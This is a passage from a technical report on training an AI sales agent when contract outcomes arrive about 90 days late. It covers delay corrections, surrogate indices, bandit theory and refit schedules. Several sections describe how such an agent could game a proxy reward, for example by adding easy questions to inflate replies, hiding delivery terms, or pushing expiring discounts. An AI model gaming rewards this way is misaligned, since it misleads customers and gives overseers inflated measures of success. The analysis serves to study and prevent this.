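Each part of the model covers one period and trains only on cases old enough to have a definite label for that period. The sales team could update the part for the first two weeks with proposals sent two weeks ago, while the part for the third month would rely on proposals sent three months ago. In tests, this method was as accurate as using Yasui and colleagues' weights.

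### Learning the delay from new arrivals

*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) trains the success and delay models on different data. Each click trains the success model once, an hour later, with a label for whether it has converted by then. Each conversion trains only the delay model, whenever it arrives. The delays of today's conversions can be misleading because they also depend on past traffic. For example, if the sales team sent ten times as many proposals as usual 20 days ago, many of today's signatures will have a 20-day delay even if that delay is normally rare. TWICE accounts for this by using the number of successes it predicted for each earlier group of clicks.

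They compared several methods on the Criteo data, using the same hourly training for each. The table shows how far each method closed the AUC gap between making no correction and knowing the final labels.

| Method | Treatment of cases without a success so far | Share of AUC gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's delay model | Uses the likelihood of still being open | 17.5% |
| Yasui and colleagues' weighting | Reduces their weight | 33.9% |
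| Wang and colleagues' label correction | Replaces the label with an estimated chance | 53.1% |
| TWICE | Predicts success so far, with delays learned from new arrivals | 81.8% |

The whole gap was only 0.0073 AUC, so these percentages describe small differences. Label correction also did worse here than in its designers' own test, where it reached 78 percent. That test refitted the model on a three-week block of stored data instead of updating it every hour. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact percentages.

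TWICE also did well in an eight-day test on a tenth of the traffic in Kwai's advertising system. It increased revenue by 1.9 percent and conversions by 2.1 percent compared with a system that already used a form of weighting. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions rose from 0.961 to 0.990. The researchers waited for the full 30-day outcomes before calculating these results, so the gains are good evidence that the correction improved final outcomes and not just early ones.

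### Outcomes that keep growing

Some outcomes are amounts rather than successes or failures. For example, a customer might sign a small contract in the first week and expand it in the second. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark for this problem that covers 82 days and 7.16 million clicks that led to purchases on the shopping platform Taobao. The outcome is the total value of a customer's purchases within 7 days of the click. Only about 40 percent of that value comes from immediate purchases, and the total recorded passes 60 percent after a day. More than half of the clicks led to repeat purchases.

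The benchmark includes models trained on fresh, incomplete labels and on older, complete ones. A model updated at every purchase with the total so far ranked customers better than one updated daily with complete totals at least a week old (an AUC of 0.8165 against 0.8055). But the model trained on complete totals predicted slightly more of the amounts to within 20 percent of the true value (25.6 percent against 25.0).

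The paper's own method, READER, trains on both corrected early totals and final totals. One part of the model estimates how much the current total will still grow, and separate parts handle single and repeat purchases. After 7 days, the model trains again on the final total and partly undoes what it learned from its last estimate. READER predicted 26.1 percent of amounts to within 20 percent. Correcting the early totals produced most of the reduction in average error. Adding the final totals raised READER's AUC from 0.8180 to 0.8235, so complete labels were still useful after the model had trained on corrected versions of the same cases.

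### Policies that change the delay

An advertising model predicts which customers will buy, but it doesn't usually write the advertisement. A sales agent writes the proposal, and the proposal can affect how soon a customer signs as well as whether they do. Compare the policy from the earlier example with one that wins fewer signatures but wins them sooner:

| | Slower policy | Faster policy |
|---|---|---|
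| Eventual success rate | 10% | 8% |
| Mean delay of successes | 30 days | 10 days |
| Signed by day 14 | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Signed by day 47 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Signed by day 90 | 9.5% | 8.0% |

With a 14-day window, the worse policy looks much better, and the better one doesn't overtake it until day 47. Li, Sha and colleagues state the underlying relation as

success rate within the window = eventual success rate × share of successes that arrive within the window.

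A low rate within the window can therefore mean few successes or slow ones, and labels from that window alone can't show which.

If the team used a predictor fitted on uncorrected 14-day labels as the reward, training would favour speed. Reducing the slower policy's mean delay from 30 days to 10 would double its 14-day success rate, from 3.7 to 7.5 percent, without winning any more customers. Without speeding anyone up, the agent would have to raise its eventual success rate from 10 to 20 percent to achieve the same increase. It may be far easier to hurry customers who would have signed anyway, for example with a discount that expires on Friday. The agent could also learn to avoid ambitious offers that need approval from a customer's board.

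GRPO wouldn't remove this bias, because the bias differs between proposals for the same customer. Some of it is present even in data that no policy has tried to exploit. In Wang and colleagues' Criteo data, the group with the shortest delays made up 25.8 percent of the conversions observed by the training date, but only 21.4 percent of all eventual conversions.

A correction that assumes the same delays for both policies can't change which one has the higher rate, because it divides both rates by the same number. If the team applies the slower policy's delays to both, it divides each 14-day rate by 0.373. This gives the correct 10 percent for the slower policy, but 16 percent for the faster one, whose true rate is 8 percent. Predicting each period separately has a similar problem. If the model uses the faster policy's results for the first two weeks and the slower policy's for the later weeks,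 it predicts an eventual rate of about 12 percent for the faster policy.

The team therefore needs to model the delay separately for each policy, or at least let it depend on the features of a proposal that affect speed. With the right delays, dividing 3.7 percent by 0.373 gives 10 percent, and dividing 6.0 percent by 0.753 gives 8 percent, so the better policy gets the higher estimate. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) uses a related approach to choose between options during an experiment, estimating eventual conversion and delay as separate hidden quantities.

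Delays are hardest to estimate for a new policy. Fourteen days after its release, the team can't have seen a delay longer than 14 days. The signatures received by then would have an average delay of 6.5 days for the slower policy and 5.4 days for the faster one, although the true averages are 30 and 10. Chapelle's likelihood accounts for this cut-off, but the estimates of longer delays then depend on the assumed exponential shape.

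Even if that shape is exactly right, early results contain little information about the eventual success rate. A policy with a 5 percent success rate and a mean delay of about 10 days would also have 3.7 percent of its proposals signed by day 14. The main visible difference would be that 66 percent of those signatures arrived in the first week, compared with 56 percent for the slower policy. The team would need about 4,400 proposals from the new policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level. If the shape is unknown, no number of proposals observed for only 14 days can determine the eventual success rate.

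With a new version every five hours, the team would have to combine results from many versions to get that much data, and so assume that their delays are similar. The TWICE method similarly assumes that delays within each group of similar clicks stay the same over 30 days. *DT-GOL* (2026) argues that corrections based on a delay distribution work poorly when conditions change quickly. A training run is meant to change the agent, and if the reward favours fast signatures, the delays get shorter and the old correction becomes too large.

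The team can still test its correction on older versions by comparing its day-14 estimate of the success rate with the actual rate on day 90. If the actual rate falls further below the estimate with each newer version, training is probably speeding up signatures more than it is winning new ones. But the team can make this comparison only 76 days after the estimate.

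## Using early signals, past events or simulations in place of the wait

The team can't check even corrected labels until the full 90 days have passed. Another approach is to train on results available sooner, such as early signals of the outcome, events that have already ended, or outcomes in a simulation. If a signal takes a week, the sales team's newest labels are about 34 versions behind the current agent instead of 432. A quick substitute may, however, stop matching signed contracts once training rewards it.

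### The surrogate index

An early signal, such as a customer's reply, is observed soon after a rollout and helps to predict the later outcome. Statisticians call it a surrogate. A trial of a treatment to prevent heart disease, for example, might measure cholesterol instead of waiting to see who becomes ill. Cursor's users react to a suggested edit within about an hour, but a customer's first reaction to a proposal may do little to predict whether they sign two months later.

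One signal is rarely enough, so the surrogate index combines several. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, define it as the expected long-term outcome given the early signals and the context:

index = E[outcome | signals, context].

Developers estimate the index from past cases with known outcomes. In the sales example, it is the share of similar past customers with the same early reactions who went on to sign. Unlike the success predictor, the index also uses what the customer did after receiving the proposal. The team could treat the index as a provisional label and refit its predictor on last week's proposals.

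Yang and colleagues prove that, in a randomized experiment, a policy's value on the index equals its value on the real outcome under two conditions. The first is surrogacy, meaning that once the signals and context are known, the action gives no further information about the outcome. This holds, for example, if the action affects the outcome only through the signals. The second is comparability, meaning that the same signals and context imply the same chances of each outcome now as in the past data. Choosing the best action requires only that the better action for each kind of customer scores higher on the index, even if the size of the difference is wrong.

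A policy trained on "customer replied within a week" could break both conditions. Suppose that 40 percent of past customers replied within a week, and 40 percent of those signed, compared with 10 percent of the others. The index is 0.40 for a reply and 0.10 for silence, so training on it rewards replies. The agent might learn to end each proposal with an easy question, such as whether Tuesday or Thursday is better for a call. If this doubles the reply rate, but the extra replies come from customers who still sign only 10 percent of the time, customers who reply will sign less often than they did in the past data, which breaks comparability.

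Suppose the agent also leaves out the delivery terms. When customers learn the terms in the second month, some withdraw, which reduces signatures by a quarter. The omission violates surrogacy because it affects signatures without affecting early replies.

| | Old proposals | With the easy question | Also without delivery terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who reply within a week | 40% | 80% | 80% |
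| Share of those customers who sign | 40% | 25% | 19% |
| Signing rate according to the index | 22% | 34% | 34% |
| True signing rate | 22% | 22% | 16.5% |

The average reward rises by more than half while signatures fall by a quarter. In a direct comparison with the old proposals, the easy question would also violate surrogacy, because customers who reply to it sign less often than those who reply without being asked it. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) cites a similar problem in health programmes, where frequent reminders could increase physical activity for a while but later reduce it or make people drop out.

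Surrogacy is more plausible if the team records more signals, such as whether the customer opened the price table, asked about delivery or brought in a finance manager. But training on the index would still favour whichever signals the agent can raise most easily, and the team can't fully test surrogacy from the data it has.

### Discounts for newspaper subscribers

Yang and colleagues tested the index at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. In August 2018, they cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers, for eight weeks. They chose these subscribers at random, with higher odds for those who seemed likely to cancel. The early signals, collected over the next six months, were payments and the number of articles read in each of 20 sections of the website. A model fitted on earlier subscribers predicted long-term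 revenue from these signals.

After 18 months, the researchers compared a policy learned from the six-month index with one learned from actual revenue. The index policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72 percent of subscribers. By contrast, policies that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts.

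The index also failed when it used only the first month's signals. The discount lasted eight weeks, so those signals couldn't show how subscribers reacted when the price went back up. Similarly, a sales team whose discount expires on Friday would learn little from Thursday's replies about how customers respond once it ends.

A second experiment in July 2019 covered about 95,000 subscribers and six offers, including gift cards and a thank-you email. The researchers estimate that the policies learned from the two experiments would bring in $4 million to $5 million over three years. That estimate relies on the index's predictions of three-year revenue, so the 18-month comparison is better evidence. The researchers also found some evidence that the relation between subscribers' features and outcomes had changed between the experiments, and they used only the newer data for the next policy.

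These results support using an index to choose among a few fixed offers. A sales agent can write proposals unlike any in the past data, so comparability is much less certain. The agent may also keep acting after the team has measured the signals. According to *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024), almost all work on surrogates covers a single action followed by signals and an outcome. If newer versions of the agent answer customers' questions in the second month, signals from the first week can't reflect the quality of those answers.

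### Splitting a forecast at the early signal

A forecaster can use an early signal even though the signal is still unknown when the forecast is made. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, split the forecast into two parts. With s for the signal, their model in the sale would be

Pr(z = 1 | h) = Σ Pr(s | h) · Pr(z = 1 | s), summed over all possible signals.

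The team can update the first factor after a week. The second needs complete outcomes, but it is the same for every kind of proposal, so the team can learn it from old proposals. Suppose the agent sends its first 20 eight-page proposals and 4 customers reply within a week. With the earlier signing rates of 0.40 for customers who reply and 0.10 for those who don't, the forecast is 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.16. In the straight-line example, the predictor returned 0.50 for such proposals, and the team would have waited 90 days for complete labels before seeing the error.

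Mann and colleagues measure the benefit by regret, the extra loss compared with the best possible forecaster. D is the number of forecasts made during one delay, and N is the number of different items. When items arrive in an unfavourable order, the regret of a forecaster that ignores signals can grow with D × N, because the forecaster has to wait for outcomes on each new item. With the split, the bound on regret grows with D + N. If D is 1,000 and N is 50, D + N is 1,050 and D × N is 50,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. If items arrive at random from a fixed mix, a forecaster that ignores signals also achieves the smaller growth rate, so the split matters most when new items keep appearing.

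The researchers tested this on about 8,300 software projects on GitHub. The forecasters predicted whether a project would receive at least three code changes in the next three weeks, and the early signal was the number of changes in the first week. After four and a half weeks, the researchers switched from quiet projects to busy ones. The split forecasters recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than the direct forecaster.

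The same signal meant different things in quiet and busy projects, so the simple split never became as accurate as a version with a correction term, which lets the forecast depend on the project as well as the signal. In a second test, on items from an online marketplace, the simple split did worse than the direct forecaster when the mix of items changed slowly, while the corrected version did about as well as the direct one. For a sales team, such a correction could eventually compensate for a failure of the surrogacy condition, but it has to learn from complete outcomes, so the first correction for a misleading signal would still take 90 days.

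### Updating beliefs as partial results arrive

The team can update its estimates repeatedly instead of choosing one moment to measure a signal. Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to for two months, but a new show has no two-month results. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) developed a method for Spotify that updates its estimates every day. The title refers to bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options while learning which is best.

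Their model starts with a belief, fitted on past shows, about how listening on each day relates to listening on every other day. It then updates this belief with whatever part of each listener's record is available. With a single early measurement, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + C / (A + B/m) × (observed early average − expected early average).

Here A is the variance of the early average between shows, B is the variance between listeners, m is the number of listeners, and C is the covariance between a show's early and long-term averages. In an invented example, listeners typically return on 2 of the first 10 days and on 8 days in all, with A = 0.25, B = 4 and C = 1. If a new show's early average is 2.6, the estimate rises from 8 to 10.1 days with 100 listeners, but only to 8.9 with 10 listeners. The algorithm then picks each show with a probability equal to its chance of being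 the best, so a promising show with few listeners still gets tried.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory and reports a live test. The researchers prove a bound on the expected loss from choosing worse podcasts. Apart from a rounding term, this bound equals the one for an algorithm that waits for complete results, multiplied by exp(−V). V measures, in nats, how much the partial results add to what complete results already show about a podcast's long-term average. The partial results don't help if V is zero, and a V of 0.7 roughly halves the bound.

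In simulations with records of 200 real podcasts, the method did almost as well as an algorithm that had all 60 days of results immediately. An algorithm that used only whether people returned on the second day did badly and did not recover. When the researchers replaced the prior belief fitted on past shows with an uninformative one, the method did no better than waiting for complete results.

The live test ran for two months and involved hundreds of millions of users. Both systems recommended shows with the aim of increasing long-term listening, but the control system learned how well a show kept its listeners only from people who had discovered it at least 60 days earlier. For recently released shows, the new method raised 60-day listening time per recommendation displayed by more than 50 percent. Across all shows, the increase was over 10 percent, although slightly fewer recommendations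 led people to try a show. Because the test measured the long-term outcome itself, it is the best evidence here that early signals can replace much of a wait.

Spotify's algorithm ranks podcasts but doesn't make them, so new shows are probably similar enough to past ones for the old link between early and later listening to hold. But a sales agent in training changes the proposals. If it learns to ask easy questions, the estimate from a predictor fitted on older proposals will rise with every reply and become more certain as replies accumulate. The sales team could still use the method safely to compare a few fixed styles of proposal.

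### Training on events that have already ended

For some tasks, developers can use old events whose outcomes are already known. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast events by showing it only information from before a chosen date. The steps were:

1. Freeze a collection of news articles at the chosen date.
2. Generate a yes-or-no question about what will happen afterwards.
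3. Have a separate language model look up the outcome in later sources, and drop questions without a clear answer.
4. Ask the model in training for four forecasts, using only the earlier information.
5. Reward each forecast with the negative of its cross-entropy loss and update the model by GRPO.

The model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The test questions all came later, and the original training data ended before any of the training events were resolved, so the model could not have memorized the outcomes.

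On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the Brier score by 27 percent, from 0.247 to 0.179. On 500 test questions generated in the same way as the training set, the score fell by 19 percent, from 0.243 to 0.198. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211 and 0.226 on the two sets. But the model was weak before training, scoring only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always answering 50 percent.

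Past events can replace the wait because their outcomes don't depend on the forecast. If a court ruled for the plaintiff in December, that ruling correctly grades any forecast made from November's information, whichever version of the model makes it. The label depends on the question rather than the rollout, so policy drift can't make it out of date. Developers can reuse the same questions throughout training without waiting for new outcomes.

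A sales agent's actions affect the outcome, so a past outcome can only be used to grade a proposal very similar to the one the customer received. If a customer signed last year and the current agent writes four new proposals from the same file, no one knows whether the customer would have signed any of them. If the team gave all four a reward of 1 because the customer had signed, GRPO would subtract the average of 1 from each reward, leaving zero, and the agent would learn nothing.

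Past sales are still useful for training the success predictor, which is itself a forecaster, but they add no information about kinds of proposal that nobody has sent.

Using past events introduces other errors. The model that looks up the outcomes can make mistakes, and dropping unclear questions leaves questions that are easier than those in real life. An article with the wrong date could reveal the answer. A company's old sales also reflect the prices and competitors of the time.

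### Live forecasts with next-day answers

*FutureWorld* stores forecasts in the evening and fills in rewards a day later. It trains the agent on live events, which avoids the risk of leaked answers and lets the agent practise searching the current web. Han and colleagues draw on 72 websites, which yield about 2,000 suitable questions a day, and keep 500 across different subjects. The agent attempts each question four times and must search the web at least once each time. The reward is the negative Brier score, −(p − z)², where p is the forecast probability and z is the outcome.

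Over five days, an average of 35.65 percent of the questions had no answer at the scheduled time because reports were late or events had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discard these questions and leave longer delays to future work. The agent therefore trains only on events that end on time, which may differ from those that run late.

The same rule would fail badly in the sale. After one day, the only known results come from customers who signed immediately, so the agent would learn only from them.

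### Simulated outcomes and replay

A simulation, unlike past records, can show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In the food wholesaler that Bansal and colleagues simulated, for example, the agents often wrote in their notes that they should restock a product, then didn't order enough. When the researchers replayed such episodes and placed the orders the agents had noted, the quarter's result improved by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales.

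The simulation also produced a misleading early signal. Training on daily scores for restocking individual products raised those scores but lowered profit over the 90 days. A purchase that looks good for one product can use up cash needed for others, add delivery fees or leave stock to spoil.

The researchers then trained a model with 27 billion parameters on the final profit. They restarted earlier runs by other models from mornings between day 60 and day 85, and the model played four continuations from each morning to the end of the quarter. A continuation scored 1 if it finished with more profit than the earlier run and 0 otherwise. The researchers subtracted the average of the four scores from each score and divided the result by that average, so a single success among four counted as +3 and each failure as −1. Because all four continuations shared the same past and random events, differences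 in profit between them came from the model's decisions.

On a simulated business not used in training, the trained agent lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained agent. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent's behaviour changed more clearly. When stock runs short, it can protect customers by buying locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price. The trained agent cancelled this protection an average of once per quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained agent. It lost more than $10,000 in one quarter out of 12, compared with three out of 12 for the untrained agent.

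Training consisted of only four updates. Each continuation covered at most the last 30 days, so the agent got no direct practice with decisions whose effects take two months to appear. It still bought too little stock in advance and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for the model that scored best on overall profit.

The main error in such training comes from the simulator's rules. In some of the simulated quarters, customers cut their orders by two thirds after three weeks of 10 percent shortfalls. In others they don't react at all, and the constant protection lowered the trained agent's profit in those quarters. A real wholesaler wouldn't know which rule its customers followed. The designers based demand on public data and consulted wholesalers, but did not test the trained agent in a real business.

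A simulated customer for the sales agent would be even harder to build, because it would have to react realistically to proposals that no real customer has seen. If the team fitted it on responses to short proposals, it would have to extrapolate to eight-page ones, just as the success predictor does. The agent could practise against it without waiting, but might learn to exploit its mistakes much faster.

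### Choosing between predicted and real tests

One way to limit such mistakes is to use a prediction when it seems reliable and run a real test when it doesn't. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, apply this to agents that write machine-learning programs, which can take hours to run. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the results of 497,056 earlier runs. Given a program, the model predicts its complete output, including error messages and the final score.

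The predicted output matched the real output for 77.9 percent of new programs on familiar tasks, compared with 41.1 percent for the best of the much larger models tested. On three tasks left out of training, the rate fell to 53.3 percent. Predictions may also become less accurate during policy training, since it too leads to unfamiliar work.

The agent uses a gate to choose which programs to run. It runs a program if the model's confidence is below a set threshold, where confidence is the probability the model assigns to the most likely of 82 results, such as a clean run or a particular kind of error. The threshold is lower for predicted successes, which are usually the longest runs, than for predicted failures, which typically crash within seconds. To help against the winner's curse, the agent also runs any program with a predicted score above the best so far, however confident the model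 is.

Across five search methods, the gate reduced the time spent on real runs by 30 to 40 percent. The average ranking of the agents' solutions changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 percentile points, mostly within the margin of error. In a separate test of one method, the gate used 19 percent less running time than skipping runs at random, with similar results, so the confidence measure does help to pick the right programs to run. However, the agent never runs programs that the model expects to exceed the time limit, so the model's least accurate predictions go unchecked.

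Ko and colleagues used the predictions to search for better programs, not to train the policy. If the policy were trained on them, it could drift toward work that the model confidently mispredicts, and the gate would then skip the tests that could reveal the error. Running real tests on a small random sample would help, much as the research agents described earlier run a tenth of groups for real.

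The sales team could use a gate to decide which unusual proposals to send to real customers, and so get more information from each customer it approaches. But Ko and colleagues' agent gets the real result before its next step, whereas the sales team would wait 90 days for the complete results of a test.

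## How often to refit when labels take months

The sales team has to choose how often to refit its success predictor, whichever labels it uses. Frequent refits seem to help much less with 90-day labels than with quick ones, because even a predictor fitted this morning is based on proposals from three months ago.

### The age of the newest labels

Say that complete labels take 90 days to arrive and 3 more days to process. Immediately after a refit, the newest labels in the predictor are 93 days old, and they keep ageing until the next refit. Their average age is therefore

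latency + processing time + refit period / 2.

| Latency | Processing time | Average age, monthly refits | Average age, daily refits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3 days | 108 days | 93.5 days | 13% |
| 14 days | 3 days | 32 days | 17.5 days | 45% |
| 1 day | 0.2 days | 16.2 days | 1.7 days | 90% |

The middle row would apply if the team used a 14-day waiting window. In the first row, an agent that gets a new version every five hours is on average 518 versions ahead of the newest labels if the team refits the predictor monthly, and still 449 versions ahead if the team refits it daily.

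The percentages don't settle the question, because daily refits make the labels 14.5 days newer in every row. The value of those days depends on how old labels do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra day of age costs the team 0.1 signatures per day, and that each refit costs as much as 5 signatures. With a refit period of T days, the total daily cost is

0.1 × (latency + processing time + T/2) + 5/T.

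The loss is lowest at T = √(2 × 5/0.1) = 10 days. Longer latency adds the same amount to the loss for every T, so it doesn't change the best refit period. If the harm grows steadily with age, a team with 90-day labels should refit as often as a team with one-day labels.

The percentages matter more if the team limits how far the policy may drift from the behaviour covered by the newest labels. This drift is roughly the training speed times the age of those labels. Within the same limit, switching from monthly to daily refits lets the team train 16 percent faster with 90-day labels and 9.5 times as fast with one-day labels. With 90-day labels, the team could get the same reduction in drift by keeping monthly refits and training 13 percent more slowly.

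The harm may not grow steadily with label age either. If a predictor is already useless when its labels are 93 days old, it can't get much worse by day 108. But on the overoptimization curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, each further step past the peak does more damage than the one before, so an extra 14.5 days could matter more if the policy has already changed a lot since it produced the labelled data.

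### Pausing the policy or training on

The team could avoid most of this drift by pausing training while it collects outcomes. It would train the agent for four days, send a cohort of proposals over the next three days, wait 90 days for the outcomes and spend three days processing them. Each round would take 100 days, so the team could complete three a year. Each refit would then use outcomes from the same version of the agent that training resumes from.

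The alternative is to keep training while cohorts overlap. Each day's proposals form a new cohort, and about 93 cohorts are waiting for labels at any time.

| | Paused rounds | Overlapping cohorts, daily refits |
|---|---|---|
| New versions per year | About 58 | About 1,750 |
| Versions between the newest labels and the current policy | At most 19 | About 449 |
| Labels on the current version before training resumes | Complete | None |

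Pausing gives up about 97 percent of the updates, which is a large loss if those updates would improve the agent, but they may not. The agent in the earlier example peaked on day 52 and had lost its whole gain by the time the labels for that day were complete, so it would have done better to stop and wait for them.

The team could also compromise by releasing a new version every 30 days. The newest complete labels would then be about three releases behind, and the team would get 12 releases a year. If each release changed the policy only a little, three releases of drift might be acceptable.

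### Regret when outcomes arrive late

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the effect of delay on regret in bandit problems depends on whether the options stay the same. Regret here is the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best single option.

In a stochastic problem, each option's outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It then doesn't matter whether a result is new or old, because both are equally informative about the option. Joulani and colleagues store results in a separate queue for each option and pass them to an ordinary learning algorithm whenever it asks for one. The delay adds at most

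sum over options of (gap to the best option × largest number of results outstanding).

Say the team chooses between two fixed styles of proposal, with signing rates of 30 and 25 percent, and sends 10 proposals a day. At most 900 results are outstanding, so the team loses at most 0.05 × 900 = 45 signatures to the delay. This limit is the same whether the team sends 10,000 proposals or a million.

In an adversarial problem, the outcomes can follow any pattern, so last quarter's best option may be this quarter's worst. Here Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the learning algorithm. Each copy makes one decision, then waits for its result before making another. If τ results are always outstanding, there are τ + 1 copies, and each makes only a small share of the n decisions. When a single copy's regret is at most f(n) without delay, the total is at most

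(τ + 1) · f(n/(τ + 1)).

For most such algorithms, f grows with the square root of n, so the delay multiplies the bound by √(τ + 1). With 900 results outstanding, the bound is about 30 times larger.

Joulani and colleagues could not prove that this multiplication was unavoidable in bandit problems, and later work improved on it. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give an algorithm whose adversarial regret grows as

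√(KT) + √D,

ignoring constants and logarithms, for K options, T decisions and a total delay of D. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) includes a lower bound showing that no algorithm can do much better in general. The delay now adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, but the added term keeps growing with the number of decisions. For two options and 10,000 proposals, each with a delay of 900 decisions, the first term is 141 and the second is 3,000.

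The second term can also be used to estimate how much frequent refits could help in a changing market. It grows with the square root of the labels' average delay, which equals the average age calculated above because labels have to wait for the next refit. Replacing monthly refits with daily ones reduces the term by 7 percent when the latency is 90 days and by 68 percent when the latency is one day.

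A team may not know whether its market is stable. The algorithm from Schlisselberg and colleagues initially treats the market as stable and sets aside options that do badly, but still tries them occasionally. It tries an option less often as more results confirm that the option is poor, and more often if the option starts doing better. If the results look too inconsistent for a stable problem, the algorithm switches to an adversarial method. A sales team could similarly keep sending a few proposals in a style it had rejected, though it would still notice a change only after 90 days.

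These results don't transfer directly to training a sales agent. The stochastic result assumes that delays don't depend on outcomes, but signatures become known sooner than failures. The team could satisfy this assumption by ignoring every result until day 90. The theory also covers a fixed list of options, while a language model can write any number of different proposals. Most importantly, bandit algorithms choose options using real outcomes, so they have no learned predictor for a policy to exploit. The theory therefore applies better to choosing between a few styles of proposal than to training an agent to invent new ones.

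### A small number of updates

If the options are stable, even three or four rounds may be enough. Clinical trials are the standard example, because doctors treat patients in groups and use one group's results to plan the next. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies a choice between two treatments with fixed success rates. Its method gives each treatment to half the patients in the first batch, then tests whether one is clearly better. If one is, all remaining patients get it. Otherwise, the next batch is also split equally. If neither treatment is clearly better by the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the one with the better average so far.

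With M batches and well-chosen sizes, the worst-case regret after T patients grows approximately as

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

| Number of batches | Growth of regret | Value for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 193 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 136 |
| 10,000 | T^(1/2) | 100 |

These values leave out constants and logarithms, but in them the benefit of more updates shrinks quickly. Moving from two batches to four removes 90 percent of the difference between the values for two batches and 10,000 batches. Three 100-day rounds followed by a final choice make four batches, so a paused schedule could choose between two stable styles of proposal almost as well as a schedule with constant updates.

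More batches help when one option is clearly better, because an algorithm that updated constantly would soon stop using the worse one. According to *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), which extends the theory to many options, the number of batches needed for the best rate in this case grows with log T instead of log log T, where T is the number of decisions. For 10,000 decisions, these values are about 9 and 2. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives results for any number of batches.

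In an adversarial problem, a few batches are not enough. With four equal batches of 2,500 decisions and no other delay, the team makes an average of 1,250 more decisions before it uses a result, and the delay term √D is about 3,500. The team would need four times as many updates to halve that term. How often to update therefore depends heavily on whether last quarter's results still hold.

### Refits that change the next data

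In policy training, a refit also affects the data for the next refit. The predictor provides the reward, so refitting it changes the policy and therefore the proposals that customers see. Performative prediction is the theory of models that change their own future data in this way. For example, a forecast that a road will be clear may draw enough drivers to fill it.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it. For example, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, estimate an average that depends on the published estimate:

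true average = 10 + ε × estimate.

If ε is 0.5, an exact refit turns an estimate of x into 10 + 0.5x, so an estimate of 20 is stable. Starting from 10, successive refits give 15, 17.5 and 18.75, halving the distance to 20 each time. If ε is 0.9, the stable estimate is 100, and each refit closes only a tenth of the remaining distance. If ε is greater than 1, every refit moves the estimate further from the stable value.

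*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a general condition for repeated refits to converge. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to the data. Repeated refits converge to a stable model if ε is less than γ/β, and each refit multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. The theory requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, which large neural networks generally don't have. The condition still suggests that a refit should change the policy's behaviour only moderately, because otherwise the next set of labels will describe a very different situation.

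Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules. In greedy deployment, the developer updates and releases the model after every data point. In lazy deployment, the developer makes many updates on data gathered under one version before releasing the next, and gathers more data each time. Both schedules converge to the stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the released model. To bring the expected squared distance from the stable model down to δ, greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ data points and 1/δ releases. Lazy deployment needs approximately 1/δ^(1/a) releases and 1/δ^((a+1)/a) data points, where the amount of data per release grows faster when a is larger.

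With δ = 0.01 and a = 2, and ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs 100 data points and 100 releases, while lazy deployment needs 1,000 data points and 10 releases. If the labels for each release took 100 days to arrive, 100 releases would take about 27 years and 10 would take less than 3. Slow labels therefore strengthen the case for collecting many outcomes on each version, if the team can send enough proposals.

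The simulations gave the same ranking as the theory. Greedy deployment did better when the data responded weakly, and lazy deployment when the response was strong. In one simulation, people changed their financial details to get a better credit score. When their response was far stronger than the theory allows, lazy deployment did much better, and it improved further when the amount of data per release grew faster. In some runs, shorter schedules made faster progress early, while longer ones did better later. But data from the current model arrived immediately, so the simulations did not test overlapping cohorts with late labels.

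### Customers who respond slowly

Customers may need time to react to a new version as well. They might welcome a new case study in spring and be tired of it by autumn. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, study populations whose behaviour depends on their earlier behaviour as well as on the current model. One of their examples is

new outcome = 1 + ε × old outcome + ε × prediction.

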